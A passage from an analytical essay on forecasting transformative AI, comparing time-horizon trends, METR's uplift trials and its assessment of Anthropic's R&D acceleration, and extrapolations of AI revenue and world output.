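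Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the trend. An AI that was better than people at software tasks of every length would in effect have an infinite horizon, which a constant doubling time never reaches. Forecasters who expect such an AI therefore expect the doublings to get shorter, either because long tasks add few new difficulties or because AI speeds up the research. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that horizons of about six months could make research inside AI companies roughly twice as fast, which would start to shorten the doubling time.

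To show how these choices affect the date, suppose that the best 80% horizon in September 2026 was eight hours, a fifth of the work week that GPT-6 Astra can manage. The true ratio is uncertain. Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. The table assumes 2,000 working hours per year.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Constant 3.6 months | Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | Immediate return to 7 months |
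|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 3.3 | September 2027 | July 2027 | August 2028 |
| 1 year | 8.0 | January 2029 | May 2028 | April 2031 |
| 125 years | 14.9 | February 2031 | January 2029 | May 2035 |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | September 2029 | Never |

The gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's thresholds is about two years if the doubling time stays constant, eight months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and four years if growth slows to its old rate. In the second case, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, because the doubling times add up to ten times the first one.

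If the Automated Coder has to match specialists who need only a tenth of the time assigned to METR's tasks, every forecast date that assumes time horizons double every 3.6 months moves a year later.

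## Measures of AI research automation

Time horizons measure what a model can do alone on tasks that a computer can check. Forecasters of the Automated Coder or the speed of takeoff would rather know how much the model speeds up people's AI research. Researchers estimate this by running randomised trials, surveying people who use AI, measuring the share of the work that AI does, or checking whether the pace of improvement in finished models has changed. These records barely go back before 2025, except for the benchmark scores used to judge finished models.

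### Randomised trials of coding

METR ran the best-known trial in the spring of 2025, and Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) describes it. METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. They picked tasks from their own to-do lists and split the large ones into pieces of an hour or two, which gave 246 tasks. The developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI tools, and then learned whether AI had been randomly allowed or forbidden for that task.

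METR compared the time each task took with the developer's estimate. Developers made their estimates before they knew whether they could use AI on the task, so bad estimates could not favour either group. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of about 0.84×, yet the developers thought AI had made them 20% more productive, an uplift of 1.2×.

The trial was small, with sixteen developers using early-2025 AI tools on mature projects. Second Thoughts accepts its result, and also some of the reports of huge gains elsewhere. The trial matters most as a warning about self-reports, because the developers thought the tools had sped them up when they had actually slowed them down.

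The negative result also causes a technical problem for forecasters. Kokotajlo extrapolates uplift minus 1, which in this trial was −0.16, and no exponential curve passes through a negative number. A forecaster can only say that the quantity was close to zero in early 2025, which leaves the growth rate almost unconstrained. A true value of 0.2 would need 2.3 doublings to reach 1, while a value of 0.02 would need 5.6.

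METR's follow-up used newer models, which did speed developers up, but the measured uplift was only 1.04× to 1.2×. METR no longer trusts the method, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), because some developers who expected AI to speed up their work declined to take part or withheld certain tasks. Suppose AI would triple a developer's speed on two of her ten one-hour tasks and make no difference to the other eight. With AI, she would finish all ten in 8 hours 40 minutes, an uplift of 1.15×. If she withholds those two tasks, METR measures no uplift.

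Many developers also now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time recorded for each task misleading. A developer might supervise three tasks together and finish them all in two hours, when each would have taken her an hour by hand. She has done three hours' work in two, but a trial that timed each task separately would make it look as if AI had halved her speed.

Both problems make the measured uplift too low, and they get worse as AI improves, because developers become less willing to work without it and run more agents in parallel. This makes the trend look flatter than it is. METR has been exploring other methods, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. That avoids asking anyone to give up AI, but somebody still has to guess how long the work would have taken without it.

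### What people report about their own work

Surveys are cheaper than trials, and they can reach the staff of the leading labs, whose uplift matters most. The most cited are the surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that a literal 4× would mean Anthropic was indifferent between its present situation and one with no AI in which every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour, including thinking, writing and meetings. Redwood thought this very unlikely. Employees who answer "four times" may mean something narrower, such as how much longer a piece of code would have taken to write by hand.

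In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the measure. METR had expected speed to increase more than value. One likely reason for the gap is that people use AI for work they would not otherwise bother to do, such as an extra chart or a small tool, and this work is worth less than the rest.

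METR also asked the same question about three dates. Respondents put the value of their work with AI at 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, and forecast 2.5× for March 2027. Uplift minus 1 rose from 0.3 to 1.0 in the first year, doubling about every seven months. The forecast implies a rise to only 1.5 in the second year, a doubling time of about 20 months. Kokotajlo assumes a doubling time of five months. Only the 2026 figure is a current report, since respondents recalled the 2025 figure from memory and guessed the 2027 one. METR found the answers broadly consistent with one another but had tentative reasons to think them too high. Its own staff, who had more cause than most to remember the 2025 trial, gave answers at the low end.

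By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting much larger productivity gains. According to The Indian Express (2026), users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR took the figure from informal Slack polls and interviews. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not mean an equal gain for the whole company.

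The 12× uplift that lab staff report evidently does not mean that AI is 60% of the way to replacing them. If 12× were on the same scale as Kokotajlo's 20× threshold, uplift minus 1 would have to grow only from 11 to 19, and the Automated Coder would arrive in about four months. But METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, according to the news outlet KSL.

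Self-reports are not always biased upwards. In February 2026, Anthropic cited a staff survey in arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR reviewed the argument and criticized the survey's sample size, coarse answer options and framing of questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion, but based on other evidence. A company would prefer low numbers when trying to show that its models are safe, but may prefer high ones when talking to customers and investors.

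### The share of the work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was under 1% in February and 26% in August. The index seems closer to the outcome than any survey, because the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher would be the top of its scale for coding and for research.

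Two published values do not determine a curve, however. If the February figure was exactly 1%, a straight line through the two values has Claude leading half the work by February 2027 and all of it a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same values reaches half by October 2026 and 90% by February 2027. Steady exponential growth from the same values would have reached 100% in November 2026, which is hard to believe given METR's October findings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd that has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automating nearly all of it by the end of that year. Todd's dates are closest to the straight line.

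The share of work Claude does also differs from how much it speeds up the work. If Claude did a share s of a fixed amount of work instantly, and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would finish 1/(1 − s) times as fast. A share of 26% would give a speed-up of 1.35×, 50% would give 2×, 90% would give 10× and 95% would give 20×. Most of the speed-up comes in the last few percentage points, where a small error in the rating makes a large difference.

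The amount of work isn't fixed. If people complete 100 research tasks a month and Claude adds 35 minor experiments that nobody would have run before, Claude leads 26% of the tasks, but the people are no faster than they were. Whether the index distinguishes this from real automation depends on how the raters weight the tasks, and Anthropic used its own models as the raters. If the company changes the rating model, part of any change in the index may come from the new rater.

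### Why doubling coding speed does not double progress

If AI made every coder at a lab twice as fast, AI progress would speed up by less than that, because the effect weakens at each of three steps in between.

Researchers do more than write code, so doubling their coding speed less than doubles their research output. If coding took half of their time before AI and they shift effort towards projects that need more coding, the standard economic model that Kwa used gives 2^0.5, or 1.41, times the research output per person. If they can't shift their effort, coding takes a quarter of the old working week, everything else still takes half, and output rises to only 1.33 times its old level. In that case, even infinitely fast coding could at most double output.

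Research also needs computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes how the two depend on each other. Researchers have ideas and write the code to test them, and R&D compute runs the tests. Without compute, researchers can't learn which ideas work, and without researchers, the chips have nothing worth running. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

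labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If labour becomes 1.41 times as productive and the number of chips stays the same, software progress speeds up by 1.41^0.55, or 1.21 times.

At the growth rates given earlier, about 3× a year from better algorithms and 5× a year from training compute, algorithms contribute 41% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, a 21% speedup in algorithmic progress speeds up total progress by 0.41 × 0.21, or about 9%.

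| Quantity | Assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | AI doubles coding speed | 2× |
| Research output per person | Coding took half of researchers' time | 1.41× |
| Software progress | Exponent of 0.55 on labour, same R&D compute | 1.21× |
| Growth of effective compute | Algorithms supply 41% of it | 1.09× |

The exact figures depend on assumptions that nobody has measured well, especially the exponents. The order of the speed-ups is more reliable, so a forecaster can't use a number from a coding survey in a takeoff model without converting it.

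The same conversion applies to counts of code. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code, and Kwa concludes that its researchers' uplift from coding agents is above 2× in every model he tried. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes code twice as wordy, the increase is only fourfold, which converts to an uplift of 2×, the square root of four. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

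### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR started with Anthropic's finished models and asked how much faster they were improving, rather than starting with coders and working forward. It published the result on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

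METR saw more of Anthropic's research than any outside group had previously seen of a leading lab's. According to Mowshowitz, METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, histories of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, surveys by team, counts of code and the company's spending on AI agents. Anthropic refused a few requests for data it considered too sensitive.

AECI, the measure that METR could discuss most openly, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a wider range for this ratio, from 1.1 to 2.9, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks.

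The result also depends on unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Including recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9×, from the 1.7× that Anthropic had given with Haiku 5.5. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out the possibility that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and then returned to its old rate. A sceptic could argue this from the public models alone, and a single jump would be a poor reason to forecast faster growth.

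When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is an artefact. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own trend could be the better guide. METR also noted that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. This fits nostalgebraist's observation that Anthropic accelerated later than OpenAI, so Anthropic may partly have been catching up.

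From this evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3× or 3×. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× this year. The estimate is somewhat more credible because the investigators began by doubting such an acceleration.

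Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's team had some disagreements about the size of the acceleration.

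The redactions matter most for forecasting further progress. METR saw no significant limit in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following twelve months. It said it was not confident in this view, which had changed several times as new information arrived. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these limits, so outside researchers can't check whether METR missed one.

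### How much of the acceleration AI explains

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other causes playing a larger part in late 2025. If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8×. At the ends of METR's range for total acceleration, 1.3× and 3×, the acceleration from AI would be 1.24× and 2.6×. These figures are much less certain than the ratio on the benchmark because they combine an uncertain total with an uncertain share.

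Under Greenblatt's formula, even 1.8× would require researchers to be 2.9 times as productive if better software supplied all of the growth in Anthropic's index. If training compute supplied 59% of the growth, as in the worked case, they would have to be about seven times as productive. The technical workers in METR's survey estimated that AI at most doubled the value of their work, and Redwood Research doubted that it had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. So either Anthropic's researchers gain far more from AI than most people do, or something else has helped.

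Tadepalli argues that computing power for experiments explains much of the difference. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but the chips used for experiments are a separate input. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more of these chips, because otherwise new ideas would have to wait to be tested. In the formula, doubling labour alone makes software progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both labour and R&D compute makes it twice as fast. Once he counts the extra compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. He says this conclusion doesn't depend on the particular formula.

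AI's share of a twofold acceleration, measured on a logarithmic scale, falls to exactly half if labour is 1.9 times and R&D compute 2.2 times what the old trend would have given. A modest error in either input could therefore move the share above or below half. METR saw internal data on such inputs, but the public version omits most of the strongest evidence, so outsiders can't use it to determine whether AI's share exceeds half.

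Part of the dispute is about which gains count as caused by AI. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers productive enough to justify them, then without AI it would have had neither the productivity nor the chips, and the gains from both count as caused by AI. But if Anthropic lost its AI tomorrow and kept the chips, progress would fall only by the part due to labour. METR's 80% and Tadepalli's figure below 50% could both be roughly right as estimates of these different effects.

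For forecasting takeoff, the narrower question of how much the acceleration depends on R&D compute matters more. If the acceleration comes mostly from AI labour, better models can keep speeding up research even when the supply of chips stops growing quickly. If it needs R&D compute to rise in step, it will weaken when the leading labs' compute can no longer grow faster than the chip market, which Epoch AI expects within a few years. Tadepalli concludes that his account supports regulations that restrict R&D compute.

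### What noise means for these measures

Most of these measures have too few comparable values for a forecaster to calculate how far they scatter around a trend, as Farmer and Lafond did for technology costs.

| Measure | Comparable values | Compared with | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trials | Two, in 2025 and 2026 | The same developers working without AI | Too low, and increasingly so |
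| Anthropic's staff reports | Several, with different questions and groups | Work without AI, as staff imagine it | Too high, by an unknown and probably changing factor |
| METR's survey | One, plus a memory and a forecast | Work without AI, as respondents imagine it | Probably too high |
| Share of R&D that Claude leads | Two published | Nothing | Unknown |
| Growth of AECI | Many models, but only one year since the change | Anthropic's earlier pace | Too high if real work improves more slowly than tests |

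These numbers differ mostly because they are based on different definitions. Asking the same people the same question every quarter would produce a trend within two years, even if every answer were too high. METR has recommended larger samples, more finely graded answers and different framing for Anthropic's surveys. METR itself uses the same wording to ask about several dates, which is worth copying.

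Averaging the measures doesn't help much either, because several depend on Anthropic. Its staff answer its surveys, its models rate the share of work that Claude leads, and it decided which evidence METR could publish. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. These statements are compatible, but the public version revealed much less about how close Anthropic was to a factor of two.

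The line mattered because Anthropic had set itself a threshold for warning of dangerous acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. When crossing a threshold has consequences for the company doing the measuring, a value just below it deserves more suspicion than one far from it.

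The main difficulty is the lack of a comparison with research done without AI. Anthropic's pace before October 2025 is a poor substitute because its researchers were already using AI, so a ratio of 1.9 leaves out whatever help they had by then. METR's 2025 trial had a proper comparison, but the method stopped working once developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Future trials will face more of this resistance, so the uplift will probably become harder to measure as it grows.

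## AI revenue and economic output

AI revenue is easier to measure than coding uplift because measuring it doesn't require guessing how customers would have worked without AI. It is also harder to inflate than a survey answer. Revenue is close to the economic change that defines transformative AI, though world output is closer.

Forecasters often treat AI revenue and world output as one quantity, partly because the simplest revenue forecast extends AI revenue until it equals world output. AI revenue has only about four years of useful data and grows severalfold each year, while world output has a long, smooth record in which AI's share is still too small to see.

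### The revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia

AI companies usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue (often one month's) scaled up to a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic. The total rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. It grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a pace equivalent to 7.5-fold a year in 2026.

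Most of that acceleration came from Anthropic, whose run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI grew more steadily. Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* puts its revenue growth at 13.8× a year for most of 2023 and about 3× a year since then.

Revenue growth slowed at both Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). It had grown since July at a pace of 2.4× a year, and the company warned in its filing of a possible sharp slowdown (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, 2026). OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly results were nearly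 20% below its internal projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

Nvidia, which sells chips to AI labs and to the cloud companies that serve them, is growing more slowly from a larger base. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion, or $463 billion at a yearly rate, for the quarter that ended in October 2026. That was 103% more than a year earlier.

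In December 2025 the AI Futures Project worked out the simplest forecast of AI revenue, which starts from about $20 billion a year and multiplies it by 4.1 annually. Reaching $100 trillion, roughly the size of world output, takes a 5,000-fold increase. At that rate it would take ln 5,000 / ln 4.1 = 6.0 years, until around the end of 2031. Growth in world output over that period would add only about seven weeks.

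The date depends heavily on whose revenue the forecaster extends.

| Revenue series | Latest yearly rate | Assumed growth | Reaches $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, long-run pace | $81 billion | 10× a year | End of 2029 |
| OpenAI, pace since 2024 | $50 billion | 3× a year | Late 2033 |
| Nvidia, pace of the past year | $463 billion | 2.03× a year | Mid-2034 |
| Anthropic, August to October 2026 | $81 billion | 2.4× a year | End of 2034 |
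| OpenAI, since September 2026 | $50 billion | None | Never |

Earlier in 2026, Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing tenfold a year once the company could no longer gain market share from OpenAI. So far it has not kept up that rate, though three months of data is too little to establish a new one.

### How hard revenue is to fake

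Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. If companies pay more for AI, it is probably doing something more useful for them. Price can differ from value, but he expects it to be below value more often than above, because of competition.

Accounting differences can still cause errors in revenue figures. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI indicated to investors that its annualised revenue for September was approaching $70 billion, but later told them it was almost $50 billion. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), the higher figure came mainly from an attempt to match Anthropic's method. When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only what the provider passes on to it.

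OpenAI had begun the year at $20 billion. A forecaster who compared that with the $70 billion figure would have calculated growth of 5.3× a year, whereas the $50 billion figure gives 3.4×. The mistake, caused by a change of definition partway through the record, would have brought the $100 trillion date forward by almost two years.

Commenters on the AI Futures Project's blog raised two further problems. Some of the revenue in 2026 comes from corporate trials, or from customers whose suppliers helped finance their purchases, and that revenue could rise without any gain in ability. Competition could also hold revenue down while ability rises quickly, if several labs sell models of similar quality.

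Even accurately reported AI revenue reflects both what You and Bye call progress, meaning better models, and diffusion, meaning more people using existing models. ChatGPT set off one burst of growth in 2023, and coding agents set off another around the end of 2025. If models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep rising for a while, so a rise in revenue is not enough to show that models have gained new abilities.

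### Erdil's case for revenue and for decades

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives the fullest argument for extrapolating revenue. Erdil, then at Epoch AI, asked which trend people were extending when they expected AI to automate all remote work within a few years. No benchmark measures that ability. Labour's share of US income is relevant, but extending its trend puts automation a century or more away. He suspected that people were extending their sense of how impressive AI is, without knowing how impressive it would have to be to automate remote work.

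Revenue at least has a level that corresponds to transformative AI. Erdil estimated it from the wages of jobs that people can do from home. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and 46% of wages go to these jobs, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives $30 trillion. He reduced this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

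He preferred Nvidia's revenue to that of the AI labs because Nvidia publishes quarterly accounts and sells to every kind of AI developer. Extrapolating its revenue growth put the $20 trillion mark seven to eight years away, in 2032 or 2033. The same calculation with the October 2026 figures gives early 2032, so the extrapolation has held up for a year and a half.

Erdil did not expect the revenue trend to keep holding. His median for the automation of remote work was about 20 years, and he gave only about a 30% chance to 10 years or less. Internet companies' revenue had doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. After the dotcom boom their growth rate fell by a factor of ten, and he counted at most two more doublings, adjusted for inflation, in the following 25 years. Nvidia's revenue had been growing roughly linearly since early 2023, with its annualized revenue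 rising by about $20 billion each quarter. If revenue kept growing linearly, automating remote work would take centuries. He considered that too pessimistic, so he chose a path between linear and exponential growth, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

Other firms have slowed at least that much. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) cites data from the investment firm ICONIQ showing that once fast-growing software companies pass $50 million in revenue, their growth rates fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. If the growth rate halves with each doubling, revenue is growing linearly.

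OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn about $131 billion a year. At 3× a year, their revenue would double in 7.6 months. If the growth rate then falls by 30% with each doubling, each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the one before. Reaching $20 trillion would take a little over seven doublings.

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Wait for $20 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 years | Mid-2031 |
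| 30% | 18 years | About 2045 |
| A third | 23 years | About 2050 |
| A half | About 100 years | After 2100 |

The first two rows are 14 years apart, so a revenue extrapolation depends mostly on how growth will slow, and AI's own record gives little evidence about that. Growth rose in 2025 and again in early 2026, then fell within a few months. The linear trend that Erdil saw in Nvidia's figures has already failed, since Nvidia's yearly rate rose by about $235 billion between October 2025 and October 2026, almost three times what the trend implied.

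There are too few comparable companies to tell whether OpenAI's projected revenue growth is realistic. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found four that passed $10 billion in revenue about as quickly as OpenAI: Moderna, Cheniere Energy, Uber and Google. Only Google later reached $100 billion, and its revenue was growing 2× a year when it first passed $10 billion, compared with 3× for OpenAI.

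Erdil's long timeline also rests on two arguments about AI itself. He doubts that AI could speed up its own development much by automating research alone, because experiments need chips and data, and because he does not think a researcher's job is much easier to automate than other remote work. He gave about a 10% chance that, in the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months without much growth in computing power. He also expects AI to need at least as much computation as the people it replaces. Nvidia's chips at the end of 2024 could do about 4 × 10^21 operations a second, roughly a two-thousandth of his estimate for all human brains. If the trend in chip prices continued for 20 years and spending were $10 trillion a year, chips could do about ten times as many operations a second as all human brains.

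The computation argument uses the brain as a yardstick, so Yudkowsky's objection to the biological anchors also applies to it. Erdil supported the argument with an economic observation, though. AI companies were earning only about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent chip, close to world output per person, and this had not risen since ChatGPT despite much better models. But Todd later found that the rental price of such chips rose 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of falling about 30% a year, which suggests that each chip had become more valuable.

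### Which revenue level is enough

Lifland accepts that revenue growth will slow but draws a different conclusion than Erdil does. He argues that a forecaster should not assume a constant growth rate, because fast-growing startups normally slow down. The forecaster also can't use past startups to predict the slowdown, because none grew to the size of the world economy and their record would imply that AI never will. Lifland argues that the forecaster therefore has to consider what AI will be able to do, and that the revenue trend then adds little.

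Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added revenue to their forecasts by converting capability scores into revenue. They assumed that the leading company's revenue was growing 5 to 7× a year, below Anthropic's historical 10×, because they expected growth to slow soon. Revenue grew faster than they had assumed. They still trusted coding uplift more because its threshold is clearer.

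Defenders of revenue as an indicator reply that it has a ceiling, because AI cannot earn much more than the whole economy produces, whereas a time horizon can grow without limit. You and Bye argue that if frontier revenue keeps tripling every year, it will reach the size of the world economy in about six years, so either growth slows before then or AI will have reshaped the economy. They do not regard six years as a reasonable forecast.

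The ceiling helps date a transformed economy. If revenue grows 4.1× a year, raising the threshold from $10 trillion to $100 trillion delays the date by only 1.6 years. The ceiling is much less useful for dating the Automated Coder, which might arrive when the leading lab earns $100 billion or when it earns several trillion. When discussing its April forecast, the AI Futures Project suggested watching for signs that AI coding revenue will soon exceed the combined income of all software engineers. If 25 million engineers earn an average of $60,000 a year, their combined income is $1.5 trillion. Coding revenue of $100 billion that tripled every year would reach that level in two and a half years. But AI that replaced every engineer at a tenth of the cost would earn only $150 billion a year, so coding revenue could pass $1.5 trillion long after the Automated Coder arrives.

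A high threshold also makes the argument partly circular. Revenue of $10 trillion probably requires AI that can do much of the world's work, so anyone who extends the revenue trend that far is already assuming that such AI will arrive on time.

### Output doublings and the speed of takeoff

Christiano measured takeoff by world output in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even this slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year over those four years, faster than the world economy has ever grown. He expected very powerful AI to come before overwhelmingly powerful AI and to have large economic effects of its own. He chose output because it sums up many such effects and because he thought it would track others, such as military advantage.

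Continuing the revenue trend gives an idea of what his definition would look like. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, or about 0.2% of world output. The table assumes that this triples every year, that all of it adds to output, and that the rest of a $100 trillion economy grows 3% a year. These assumptions are crude, because some AI spending replaces other spending and some of AI's value never appears as revenue.

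| Years after August 2026 | AI revenue | World output | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.6 trillion | $103 trillion | 3.4% |
| 2 | $1.8 trillion | $108 trillion | 4.1% |
| 3 | $5.4 trillion | $114 trillion | 6.3% |
| 4 | $16 trillion | $129 trillion | 12% |
| 5 | $49 trillion | $164 trillion | 28% |
| 6 | $146 trillion | $265 trillion | 61% |

World economic growth stays within its ordinary range for the first two years, even as AI revenue grows ninefold. The first four-year doubling of world output ends after 5.6 years, and the first one-year doubling starts about two months later, so this barely counts as a slow takeoff. If AI revenue grew 4× a year, the one-year doubling would begin before the four-year doubling ended. AI companies have recorded growth rates both above and below the threshold between these two outcomes.

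In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo objected to using GDP for these forecasts. He argued that the date that matters is the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risks from AI, and that this could come before output accelerates. Because new technology takes years to spread through an economy, AI that is very good at research, persuasion or strategy could shift power decisively while most firms work as before. By Christiano's definition, such a takeoff would be fast even if the preceding years had been full of disruption and warnings. Kokotajlo suggested looking directly at features of the takeoff, including how many serious accidents occur before the decisive systems arrive, how widely people recognise the danger and how many groups are competing.

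His forecasts now depend on that order of events. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). In the table, AI adds about 0.4 percentage points to world economic growth in the year to August 2027. Growth often varies by more than that for ordinary reasons.

Erdil would expect the opposite order, with output rising before AI can replace researchers. If automating research is about as hard as automating other remote work, AI will already be earning trillions by then. Most of the disagreement over whether rising output will serve as a warning is about how hard research is to automate compared with other remote work. Coding agents set off the 2026 revenue boom, and coding is the part of research that AI has automated furthest, which slightly favours Kokotajlo's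 view.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus looked in economic statistics for early signs of a singularity, a point after which improvements in computing make growth accelerate sharply. Whether this happens depends on how easily information technology can replace other things.

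One group of tests concerns how people divide their spending. Suppose that information goods improve by 30% a year and everything else by 1%. If information goods make up 5% of spending, the economy grows about 2.5% a year, and if they make up half, it grows 15.5%. As information goods get cheaper, people might spend a growing share of their income on them, and growth would accelerate. Or people might spend a shrinking share, leaving most of the economy in sectors that improve slowly, such as care and teaching, and cheap computing would do little for overall growth.

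The other tests concern how firms produce. If computers and other capital can easily replace workers, a larger share of income should go to the owners of capital, the economy should use more capital for each dollar of output, and productivity growth should speed up.

Most of the tests came out negative. Productivity growth, for example, had not accelerated. Capital's share of income had been rising, as the theory predicts, but much too slowly for a singularity to be near. If that share starts at 40% and rises by half a percentage point a year, it takes 80 years to reach 80%. Erdil cites Nordhaus as thinking that a singularity might be more than a century away.

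Nordhaus's data predate ChatGPT, so they don't cover the growth in AI revenue since 2023. New data might not help much yet. Suppose all the AI revenue in the table goes to owners of capital, whose share of income starts at 40%. Their share rises to about 43% after three years, a change economists could attribute to many other causes. It reaches 48% after four years and 58% after five, when world output is already growing 28% a year.

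These measures change so close to the outcome that they give almost no warning. A capital share of 58% would strongly confirm that AI was transforming the economy, but by then most people would already know. Negative results are weak evidence against an imminent change, because the tests would also have been negative two years before the growth in the table took off. Revenue changes earlier, but it doesn't reflect what a lab does with a model it keeps for its own research.

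## Linking a steady trend to a quantity close to the outcome

No known quantity has both a long, regular record and an obvious threshold for transformative AI, so forecasters combine quantities. They extrapolate a steady one, such as training compute or a capability index. They then use a link, a relation fitted to past data, to convert its future values into those of a quantity closer to the outcome, for which they can set a threshold.

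A short chain can use a single link, such as the rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five ECI points. If the ECI rises 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months. A forecaster who thinks that an Automated Coder needs a horizon 250 times today's would expect to reach that horizon after about eight doublings (40 points), which would take 32 months. Extending the horizon trend directly would give much the same date. The chain is more useful when the inputs driving the trend are about to change. If chips become scarce, for example, the forecaster can assume slower ECI growth and calculate how much later the horizon reaches its threshold.

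### From computing power to the share of tasks automated

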